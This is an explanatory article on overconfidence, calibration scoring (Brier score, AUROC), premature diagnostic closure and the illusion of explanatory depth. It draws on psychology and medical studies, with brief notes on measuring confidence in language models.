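# How success breeds overconfidence and premature closure of belief in people and AI systems

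## What do overconfidence, calibration and premature closure mean?

Overconfidence is having more confidence than one's evidence, knowledge or skill justifies. Psychologists have measured it in quiz takers and doctors, and researchers in several fields have proposed it as a cause of wars, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. Computer scientists now measure it in AI systems with largely the same tools. Success is one suspected cause of overconfidence. Someone whose forecasts keep coming true has good reason to trust the beliefs behind them, but may come to trust them more than that record justifies. Premature closure is a related error in which a person finds an answer that seems to work and stops considering others before the evidence justifies stopping.

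Moore and Dev (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Overconfidence*, distinguish overconfidence from confidence and optimism because only overconfidence is judged by comparing a person's belief with some benchmark of what they ought to believe. A surgeon who is 99% sure of each operation and succeeds in 99 out of 100 is very confident but not overconfident. In the most common optimism questionnaire, people report whether they usually expect the best in uncertain times. The questionnaire does not record what happens to them afterward, so it cannot show whether they expected too much.

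A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that computes how probable each possible next fragment of a text is. It writes by choosing one fragment after another. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running code, and uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers can measure how confident a model is without assuming that it has feelings, either by asking it to state its confidence as a percentage or by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

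### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and success rate. If a person is well calibrated, 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence are true. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration for language models as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence attached to an answer and Z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so the outcome of a single answer held at 80% can't show that 80% was the wrong confidence.

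Suppose someone answers ten quiz questions, is 90% confident in each answer, and gets six right. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 percentage points, and this gap is the simplest measure of overconfidence. Bad luck could produce the same gap on so few questions, but someone with a true 90% chance on each question, independent of the others, would get six or fewer right just over 1% of the time.

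The usual way to score such a person comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from announcing whatever would earn a good mark in place of what they believed. His score takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, squares it and averages over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and lower is better. In the quiz, each right answer costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the mean is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Had the person said 60% throughout, each right answer would have cost 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for a mean of 0.24. (Brier himself added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are double those of the modern version.)

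Honesty pays under this score, and a line of algebra shows why. If the true chance of being right is q and the person states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the person states, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. In the quiz, (p − q)² is 0.09, the penalty for overconfidence, and the last term is 0.24, the penalty for not knowing the answers. A scoring rule is proper if stating the honest probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists the Brier score as strictly proper.

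Some scoring rules that look sensible don't reward honest probabilities. If the score were the plain distance between probability and outcome, without the squaring, the quiz taker would score 0.48 for an honest 60%, 0.42 for 90% and 0.40 for claiming certainty on every question. Lower scores are better, so the most overconfident statement would get the best score. Under Brier's rule, a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them can expect a worse score than he would get by stating honest probabilities.

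### Discrimination

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. If it rains on 30% of days and she forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, her forecasts match the overall frequency of rain but don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Forecasts taken from long-run climate records are calibrated by construction but often too spread out to be informative, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. In Brier's own illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored a better 0.19 because the forecaster could partly tell the wet occasions from the dry ones.

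Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

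Here are four people who each answer ten questions and get six right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Stated confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | +30 points | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong | +37 points | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

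The person who says 99% when right and 95% when wrong has the worst Brier score in the table but perfect discrimination. Anyone who learned this pattern could separate the right answers from the wrong ones without a mistake. That is impossible with the person who says 60% every time, because the number is the same for right and wrong answers. Psychologists call calibration and discrimination "metacognitive calibration" and "metacognitive sensitivity". *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) similarly explains that poor calibration leads a user to misread the confidence score, while zero sensitivity makes the score uninformative.

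This distinction matters in studies of language models. Many report expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated an estimator that gave the same confidence for every answer. It had a perfect calibration error but chance-level AUROC, which also proves that calibration error is not a proper scoring rule. AUROC can be misleadingly high too. In the same simulation, an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer reached an AUROC of 0.83.

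Real measurements show the same pattern. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers and a signal taken from its internal computations. Their calibration errors were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet agreement had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards sorting answers into groups with different success rates. The calibration comparison is somewhat rough because the pooled figures cover different sets of questions for each signal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gathers published AUROC values for models answering realistic factual questions, and most fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The person in the last row of the table would be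 near the bottom of that range.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Researchers have used the one word for several different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the literature into three.

Overestimation is believing that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A man who expects to paint his flat in one weekend but needs three has overestimated himself. About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted examined this form of overconfidence.

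Overplacement is rating oneself higher relative to others than the facts support. People who correctly believe they are above average are not overplacing themselves, but a driver who believes she is the safest on her street is doing so if half her neighbours have better records.

Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. For example, a commuter says he is 90% certain that his drive will take between 40 and 45 minutes, when it actually takes anywhere from 30 to 70. His best guess may be excellent, but the range he gives is too narrow. Moore and Healy formally describe a person's belief as a probability distribution over their possible scores. Overestimation means that the distribution's average is too high, and overprecision means that its spread is too small.

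People can therefore be overprecise without overrating themselves. A student who is certain she failed an exam, but passed, was overprecise and also underestimated herself. Overprecision and overestimation do merge in the quiz above, where people state their confidence in one answer at a time, because being too sure that an answer is right also means overrating one's performance on it. Moore and Healy separate the two by asking about the score on a whole quiz. They also offer a theory, based on how little people know about others' results, of why overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions.

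### Sure of what?

A person or a machine can be confident in a particular answer, in its own ability, or in its model of how the world works, and a success does not support all three equally.

A case discussed in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) illustrates the difference. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis and prescribed steroids and another drug that suppresses the immune system. He improved and went home. Over the next month he felt well, but scans showed the masses growing. Four months after his first visit he returned, confused and struggling with language, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Reviewers of his records found that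 the vasculitis diagnosis had gradually gone from "provisional" to "certain" during the follow-up, both in the notes and in the doctors' minds.

"This man has vasculitis" is an answer. "We rarely miss a tumour" would be a belief about ability, and "If these drugs help, the disease is vasculitis" would be part of a model of the world. The man's improvement strongly supported the diagnosis only if something like that last claim was true. It was false, because steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions, including brain tumours with swelling around them. The treatment succeeded in making the patient feel better, but this was only weak evidence about which disease he had.

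A language model may also answer a question correctly and still give a poor estimate of how often it gets such questions right. An AI agent that has completed a hundred tasks may still be wrong about why its actions work, if none of those tasks exposed the error.

### Premature closure

Newman-Toker identifies the doctors' error as premature closure, a term with a history in medical research. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, gave three case summaries to physicians, residents and medical students and asked for a complete and precise list of each patient's problems. Premature conclusions were frequent, independent raters largely agreed on which conclusions were premature, and experienced doctors seemed to reach them as often as students did. A year later, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis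 of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, audited real records and judged the diagnosis unjustified in 24 of 35 cases. Other physicians accepted those diagnoses without question.

Premature closure is the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. This standard definition comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death, and found that premature closure was the most common cause. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Because the sample included only known errors, it left out doctors who stopped early and were right, so the study cannot show how often stopping early does harm.

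In psychology, *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) explains closure through motivation. It describes a need for closure, which is a desire for definite knowledge on some question. This need is stronger in some people than in others, and circumstances can also bring it on. It produces an urge to reach an answer as soon as possible, called "seizing", and an urge to keep that answer for as long as possible, called "freezing". The vasculitis case looks more like freezing, though nothing in the record shows that the doctors wanted certainty for its own sake. The medical term refers to a fault in reasoning, whatever caused it, and Kruglanski and Webster propose one possible cause.

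Premature closure and overconfidence often occur together, but either can occur without the other, because how strongly someone holds a belief is separate from whether they are still looking for evidence about it. A tired doctor may stop investigating once she has a diagnosis she considers only 60% likely, and a scientist may keep testing a theory he is far too sure of.

Stopping the search is often right, because continuing takes time and, in medicine, can mean another biopsy for the patient. Newman-Toker thinks vasculitis was a reasonable working diagnosis and the treatment a reasonable response to it. He also considers it natural, and often sound, for doctors to treat a patient's response to treatment as another diagnostic test. But they rarely ask how good a test it is. If vasculitis had been the only candidate diagnosis the drugs could relieve, the same improvement would have justified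 near certainty. Certainty after success is a fault only when it exceeds what the evidence supports. Someone who gains no confidence from successes that rule out the alternatives is also miscalibrated, because they are underconfident.

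## How overconfident are people, and how much of it comes from the way it is measured?

Psychologists have measured ordinary people's calibration since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with quiz questions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early experiments and concluded that in most tasks people overestimate how much they know. Later critics argued that a gap between confidence and accuracy can also come from the choice of questions or from random error. These two factors explain much, but not all, of the overconfidence in the classic studies.

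### Quiz questions and ranges

In the best-known design, a person reads a question with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. She picks one and states the probability that she is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Hazard and Peterson used this design in 1973 with 40 members of the armed forces at the US Defense Intelligence School and found substantial overconfidence. Lichtenstein found much the same with employees of her research institute, as did Phillips and Wright, who gave British students different questions.

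Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also set two nearly impossible tasks. In one, people judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch. In the other, they studied a stock's price chart and predicted whether the price would be higher or lower three weeks later. They were right 53% of the time on the sketches and 47% on the stocks, both close to chance, and they were no more accurate when they were more confident.

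In a second design, people estimate a number, such as the shortest distance from England to Australia, by giving a low and a high value that they are 98% sure lie on either side of the truth. The truth should fall outside this range 2% of the time, but in the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it typically did so 20 to 50% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa ran the most famous of these experiments at Harvard Business School with students who knew the basics of decision analysis. In two of their groups, the students' ranges missed the truth 39% of the time, and still missed it 23% of the time after the experimenters had shown them their results and urged them to widen their ranges.

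The overconfidence in Brown's 1973 experiment is harder to excuse, because he gave people the historical record of each quantity. Before guessing a future value of the consumer price index, for example, they saw its value for every quarter of the previous eight years. The truth still fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by copying the lowest and highest values from the record. Later researchers more often asked for 90% ranges. Moore and Healy report that in studies before theirs, such ranges contained the truth only 30 to 50% of the time.

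Some people in these early studies were well calibrated. Weather forecasters state probabilities every working day and soon learn what happened. In two experiments, they gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the next day's high temperature. The temperature fell outside those ranges 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other, close to the 25% expected from perfect calibration. In a 1974 study, students taking a classroom exam said they were certain of their answers to most questions, and 98.7% of those answers were right.

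The wording of the question also made a large difference. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked one group for the ends of a 98% range and another for the probability that a quantity exceeded particular values, for instance that Canada's population in 1973 was above 25 million. The miss rate was 34% in the first group and 5% in the second. The groups had only seven to nine members each, and the values the experimenters chose may have given clues to the true answers. Even so, it is hard to give a single figure for how overconfident people are when the method of asking can change the miss rate this much.

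### The hard-easy effect

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 16 of their own two-choice experiments. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were more confident on easier tests, but their confidence rose less than their accuracy. On the hardest test, their average confidence was therefore at least 22 points above their accuracy, and on the easiest it was at least 6 points below. This pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect.

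Sorting questions by difficulty after people have answered them can produce the same pattern artificially. If a researcher calls questions hard because a group got them wrong, the group will have been merely unlucky on some of them, and its confidence will look too high. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore used earlier people's answers to pick 50 hard and 50 easy questions and gave them to two new groups, whose calibration was essentially the same as when questions were sorted afterward.

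Expertise made little difference to calibration when the questions were equally difficult. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on each set and were no better calibrated in their own field.

### Moore and Healy's theory

Moore and Healy explain the hard-easy effect without assuming that people flatter themselves. Someone who has just finished a quiz has the score she expected beforehand and a rough impression of how she did. The impression may be wrong, so a sensible estimate of her score lies between the two. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate of their scores should stay closer to her original expectation.

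Suppose she expected everyone to score 5 out of 10. After the quiz, she estimates her own score by moving 80% of the way from 5 to her impression of how she did, but she moves only 40% of the way when she estimates other people's scores. For simplicity, suppose also that her impression is correct and everyone gets the same score.

| Everyone's actual score | Her estimate for herself | Her estimate for others | Result |
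|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (easy quiz) | 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2 | 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.6 | She underestimates herself but thinks she beat the others |
| 1 (hard quiz) | 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 | 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 | She overestimates herself but thinks the others beat her |

The 80% and 40% depend on how uncertain she is about three things. In the model, a person's score is the average score on the quiz plus a personal part that reflects her skill or luck. Her impression is that score plus some error. Call the variances of these three quantities v_S for the quiz average, v_L for the personal part and v_E for the error. If all three follow normal distributions, Bayes's rule gives the fraction of the way she should move towards her impression:

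- for her own score, (v_S + v_L) / (v_S + v_L + v_E)
- for someone else's score, v_S / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

With variances of 2, 2 and 1, the fractions are 4/5 and 2/5. The second is smaller because her own skill and luck affect her impression but have no bearing on anyone else's score. (Moore and Healy's article prints the second fraction, in another form, as the one for a person's own score. Under their stated assumptions it belongs to other people's scores, and the direction of their predictions does not change.)

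They tested the theory on 82 students, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes. The students earned money for their rank and for accurate probability estimates, under a scoring rule that rewarded honesty. Before the quizzes, the students expected to score 5.36 on average and expected the same score from a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
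|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The easy and hard quizzes moved both kinds of error in the predicted directions. The students saw their results after every quiz, but their estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds. The theory predicts this, because people who already use poor information sensibly have little to correct.

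The theory also explains an old contradiction in the literature. Researchers who reported overestimation had mostly used hard trivia questions, while those who reported that most people think they are above average had asked about easier things, such as driving. The theory fits the finding that learner drivers tend to rate themselves below average and experienced drivers above it. People may still flatter themselves, but the theory shows that overestimation on a hard test, or overplacement on an easy one, is weak evidence that they do.

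### Trick questions and random error

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that much of the overconfidence in quiz experiments came from the choice of questions, and Peter Juslin made a similar case. People often rely on clues that usually work. Someone asked which of two cities is farther north might choose the one with colder winters. If this clue gives the right answer for 80% of city pairs, she is well calibrated when she says she is 80% confident. But quiz writers like surprising pairs such as Rome and New York, where the milder city, Rome, is farther north. A quiz full of such pairs would lower her accuracy without lowering her confidence.

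Lichtenstein and colleagues warned in 1976 about "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Their hardest test may have contained some, since people answered only 43% of its two-choice questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. Gigerenzer and his colleagues recommended drawing questions at random from a subject people know. Overconfidence shrinks when researchers do this. Moore and Healy respond that a random draw includes many easy questions, and that underconfidence on these can offset overconfidence on the hard ones.

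*Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) reports an experiment that changed the difficulty without changing the questions. Adults guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, and a guess counted as correct if it was within 3 pounds for some participants and within 40 pounds for others. People under the strict rule overestimated their scores by 1.35 points out of ten, while people under the lenient rule underestimated theirs by 1.93. Overplacement was instead greater under the lenient rule, as Moore and Healy's theory predicts. Everyone saw the same photographs, so misleading pictures cannot explain the reversal.

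Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised a different objection in 1994, that random error in people's judgments can make them look overconfident. Suppose a person's true chance of being right is 60% on half the questions and 80% on the other half, and the confidence she states is always ten points off, as often too high as too low. She is then right 80% of the time when she says 90%, which looks like overconfidence, and 60% of the time when she says 50%, which looks like underconfidence. Yet her average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so she is not overconfident overall. This is regression to the mean. Extreme judgments tend to be extreme partly by chance, so the true chance of being right is usually closer to the average.

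Errors like these cancel out over a whole test, so they cannot explain why someone's average confidence is too high unless the answer scale prevents them from cancelling. On a two-choice question, people may not state less than 50%, so someone who can only guess can err only upward. The nearly impossible tasks with sketches and stock charts therefore had some overconfidence built into their design.

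Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, also objected that people should expect to be well calibrated only on questions they regard as independent, unless they learn the outcomes as they go along. If ten answers on a history quiz all depend on one date that a student is 80% sure she remembers, she will get all ten right or all ten wrong, and either result will make her 80% look mistaken. Kadane and Lichtenstein nonetheless suspected that the earlier findings of overconfidence were sound. The problem is probably small for quizzes whose questions have little in common, such as those about absinthe and magazine sales. It would matter more for someone whose forecasts all depend on the same theory.

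### Why overprecision is harder to explain away

These objections weaken the evidence for overprecision less than the evidence for the other two forms of overconfidence. Moore and Healy had their students state a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10. For each set of estimates, they found the range of scores whose total stated probability was closest to 90%. That total averaged 90.5%, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. Before the students had seen a quiz, their ranges contained the actual score 55.1% of the time. Afterwards the figure was about 85%, which was still too low. Overprecision appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes, and in estimates of both the students' own scores and other people's. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to predict when overprecision should occur.

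Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a book by Moore, argue that regression affects overprecision too. If people's ranges contain random error, they say, 90% ranges will probably be too narrow and 50% ranges too wide. Regression of this kind cannot be the whole explanation, because the 50% ranges in the early experiments were usually too narrow as well. In the two Alpert and Raiffa groups that missed 39% of the time, the 50% ranges contained the truth 33% of the time. In 1974, Hession and McCarthy told people to check that their 50% ranges covered half the probability. Most of those who made changes narrowed their ranges, which ended up containing the truth only 25% of the time. Moore and Healy also found overprecision when they repeated their analysis with 50% ranges.

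Overprecision does not turn up under every method of measuring it. Prims and Moore asked people how likely a randomly chosen participant was to get each possible score on the weight-guessing task. The variance of people's answers was 2.76 in the easy condition, where the actual scores had a variance of 1.07, and 3.43 in the hard condition, where the actual variance was 1.24. The estimates were much more spread out than the actual scores, which looks like too little confidence, but some of the extra spread comes from the measure. A person who does not know the average score should spread her estimates more widely than the scores themselves, to allow for being wrong about the average.

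### Are the least skilled people the most overconfident?

Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most, a pattern now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. They proposed that unskilled people cannot see their own mistakes because recognising them takes the same skills as doing the task well. Critics accept that the pattern appears in the data but argue that it doesn't require Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

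Krueger and Heck showed why by simulating 5,000 people whose true scores averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 15. The simulated people's estimates of their own scores had the same average and spread, and correlated with their true scores at 0.55. On average, people with a true score of 35 would estimate about 42, and those with a true score of 65 would estimate about 58. Low scorers therefore overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves, even though the simulation does not assume that unskilled people are worse at judging themselves.

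Random error of this kind produces equally large mistakes among low and high scorers. If low scorers are further off, there must be another cause, but it could be a tendency among people in general to rank themselves too high. Moore and Healy's theory predicts that people do this on easy tests. It predicts that they rank themselves too low on hard tests, in which case the best performers would be the most mistaken about their rank.

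Discrimination, the difference between people's confidence in their right and wrong answers, gives a more direct test of Kruger and Dunning's explanation. If unskilled people cannot recognise their mistakes, this difference should be small. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) asked French-speaking medical students, residents and physicians to judge 12 statements about vaccine efficacy and p-values, and to say how sure they were of each judgment. Those who got only 3 right were 32.5 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, compared with 14.2 points for those who got 8 right. Kruger and Dunning's explanation predicts the reverse. The result counts against their explanation but does not refute it, because few people scored as low as 3 and participants who are very confident in everything have little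 room to show a gap.

The survey also included a problem that most clinicians got badly wrong. They had to work out the chance that a patient with a positive COVID-19 test was infected. The test detected 90% of infections and correctly cleared 99% of uninfected people, but the disease was rare, so the right answer was only 26%. If 40 people in 10,000 are infected, 36 of them test positive, but so do about 100 of the 9,960 who are uninfected, and 36 out of 136 is 26%. Of the 681 participants who attempted the problem, 15% came within five points of the answer. Another 38% answered about 90%, apparently confusing the question with what share of infections the test detects.

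Median confidence was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants set it by adjusting the width of a band around their answer, so 80 does not mean an 80% chance of being right, and subtracting 15 from it would not meaningfully measure overconfidence. Researchers have also known for decades that this kind of problem misleads doctors, which leaves the result open to the objection about trick questions. But doctors do have to interpret positive tests, and the share of correct answers rose from 9% to 21% when the problem gave numbers of patients instead of percentages.

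### Is overconfidence a stable trait?

In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore tested whether the same people are overconfident across different tasks. About 400 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed ten people's weights, then estimated their own and other people's scores on each task. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.12 for overestimation (of one's own score) and 0.10 for overplacement (of oneself relative to others), but it was 0.68 for overprecision (being too sure that one's estimates are accurate). The pattern was similar when some of the fans returned ten months later.

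Part of the inconsistency may come from the short tests, because a score on ten questions depends heavily on luck. In the 1970s, Lichtenstein and Phillips simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. Even with 100 questions, she could look perfectly calibrated up to half the time.

The high figure for overprecision has a weakness too. Li and colleagues always measured it with sliders, which people moved to show how they thought other participants' scores were distributed. Someone who habitually spreads the sliders widely would look consistent across tasks whatever she believed. In further experiments, the researchers measured people's certainty about a single estimate in four ways: with the sliders, a seven-point rating, a 90% range and a bet of up to a dollar. Agreement among the four measures fell below the researchers' benchmarks. They concluded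 that overconfidence depends more on the situation and the method of asking than on the person.

Prims and Moore found that the link between age and overconfidence also depended on how they measured it. Older people gave more precise probability estimates than younger people but did not clearly overestimate or overplace themselves more. When they asked for ranges instead of probabilities, the link between age and precision disappeared.

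## Why do people think they understand how things work better than they do?

Most adults have closed thousands of zippers, almost always successfully. This is good evidence that they can use a zipper, but very weak evidence that they know how its teeth lock together. In 2002, Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they can explain, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. It differs from the errors in the quiz studies because people are judging their understanding of a whole mechanism, not their confidence in a single answer.

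### Rozenblit and Keil's experiments

The participants first learned to use a seven-point scale. Rozenblit and Keil showed them what shallow, partial and deep understanding would look like, with a crossbow as the example. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the main steps that followed:

1. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, including zippers and can openers.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these, showing how each step caused the next, and rated their understanding again.
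3. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. For a lock, such a question might be how a burglar could pick it.
4. They read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding once more.

The question in the third step can reveal that someone's fluent explanation is wrong, and the expert's account shows people what a complete explanation looks like.

People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, later measured the drop with 50 people who explained devices and 49 who explained mental disorders, for instance how the symptoms of depression develop. The average rating across both groups fell from 3.59 to 3.03. It fell further for devices than for disorders, mainly because people had rated their understanding of devices higher at the start.

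People might give high ratings only because they do not expect to have to justify them. Rozenblit and Keil checked this by warning participants that they would be tested. The warning reduced the drop in ratings but did not eliminate it, according to a passage from their article quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *the illusion of understanding* (2015).

The drop in ratings does not measure how little people know, because both ratings are their own opinions. In a British experiment from 2006, 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, rated their knowledge of bicycles and then added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch. Forty-four percent made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. Some ran the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing skills were not the main reason, because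 40% also made a mistake when they only had to choose the right picture from four. Yet the average rating only fell from 4.6 before the test to 4.5 after it. If people do not notice their mistakes, their ratings can therefore drop only slightly even when there is a large gap in their knowledge.

### Recipes, capitals and movie plots

People's ratings of their knowledge fall by different amounts depending on what they have to explain, which suggests that they overrate some kinds of knowledge more than others. Rozenblit and Keil compared devices with facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of movies. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories than for devices.

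The exception for stories is less well supported than the one for procedures. Ethan Meyers tested both again in his doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, and found a drop for familiar movie plots but not for common procedures.

The result for capitals can be reconciled with the quiz studies, in which people were overconfident about plain facts. Someone asked to rate how well she knows the capital of Finland will probably try to recall it before giving her first rating. If she recalls the wrong city, recalling it again gives her no reason to lower the rating. The method mostly detects overconfidence that people can discover for themselves by trying to do something.

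Children show a similar pattern. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, ran two studies with 48 children each in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. Second and fourth graders clearly lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices after trying to explain them, but children did not do so for procedures. A child whose rating stays the same may have judged himself correctly from the start or may not have noticed that his explanation was poor. Mills and Keil also asked adults to rate the explanations, which provided a standard other than the child's own opinion.

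### Why shallow knowledge feels deep

Rozenblit and Keil proposed that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. Everyday language makes this mistake easier. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a person trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker asks, "How does this work?" She wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. When people rate their understanding of a device, they may likewise answer an easy question about its use instead of a harder one about its mechanism. Success encourages the mistake because the speaker plays music for anyone who presses the right button, even if they know nothing about radio.

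People may also confuse one level of explanation with another. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes how people who understand something at the observable level assume they also understand the underlying mechanism. For example, someone who knows that rainbows need both sun and rain may feel that she understands rainbows, even if she cannot explain why raindrops separate the colours. Visible parts can have the same effect with devices, as when a person sees the gears of a can opener and thinks she understands how they work.

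These mistakes can last for years because people rarely have to explain how things work. A cook who misremembers a recipe finds out on cooking it, but almost nobody ever has to explain a zipper. Rozenblit and Keil also pointed out that explanations have no obvious end. A recipe is complete once the food is cooked, but someone explaining a lock can always ask how a smaller part works. This makes it hard to judge in advance how much of an explanation is missing, and it may be why procedures are an exception.

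Another proposal is that people count other people's knowledge as their own. Zeveney and Marsh asked participants how well society as a whole understood each device or disorder. Those who thought society understood it well tended to rate their own understanding higher too. The correlations were about 0.3 before participants tried to explain the device or disorder and about 0.4 afterwards, when their ratings should have been more realistic. If borrowed knowledge were the main source of the illusion, one would expect the correlations to weaken as the illusion faded. But this evidence is hard to interpret, because participants were asked about society only after trying to explain, which may have changed their answers.

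Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) list other possible causes in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. People seem to overrate their knowledge more when they think they ought to have it. For instance, they overestimate their understanding of inflation more than their understanding of the stock market. Thinking about an object abstractly may also hide gaps that a more concrete description would make obvious. These causes could all operate at once, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

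Shallow knowledge has advantages too. Keil has argued that a rough idea of what causes what may be enough to get by, and that storing every detail would overload people's memory. On this view, people reasonably do without the details, and their mistake is to believe they have them. That belief can still do harm, because people who think they already understand something have little reason to keep asking about it.

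### Does explaining reveal specific gaps?

The standard explanation is that people lower their ratings of their own understanding because trying to explain something shows them exactly what they do not know about it. For example, a person starts to explain how a zipper works, cannot say what the slider does to the teeth, and realises that she understands zippers less well than she thought.

Zeveney and Marsh tested whether people have to explain a topic to realize they understand it less well than they thought, or whether thinking hard about it is enough. They asked 100 people to rate their understanding of eight mental disorders. Half then explained each disorder, while the other half listed as many of its characteristics as they could. The average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained, but barely changed among those who made lists, going from 2.97 to 3.02. Listing what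 they know does not seem to show people the same gaps in their understanding.

Meyers and colleagues tested a different part of the standard account. If people lower their ratings because they have found gaps in their knowledge of zippers, they should not also lower their ratings for helicopters. In the first of three experiments, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the other five devices as well as the one they had explained. Similarity between the devices made no detectable difference.

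This experiment had no comparison group, and people often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, even if nothing has happened in between. They may also suspect, on hearing the question again, that their first answer was too generous. In the second experiment, with 327 people, some participants therefore copied out a description of a room instead of explaining a device. Their ratings fell half as much as the ratings of those who explained a device. Part of the drop in earlier studies without such a group may therefore not have been caused by explaining.

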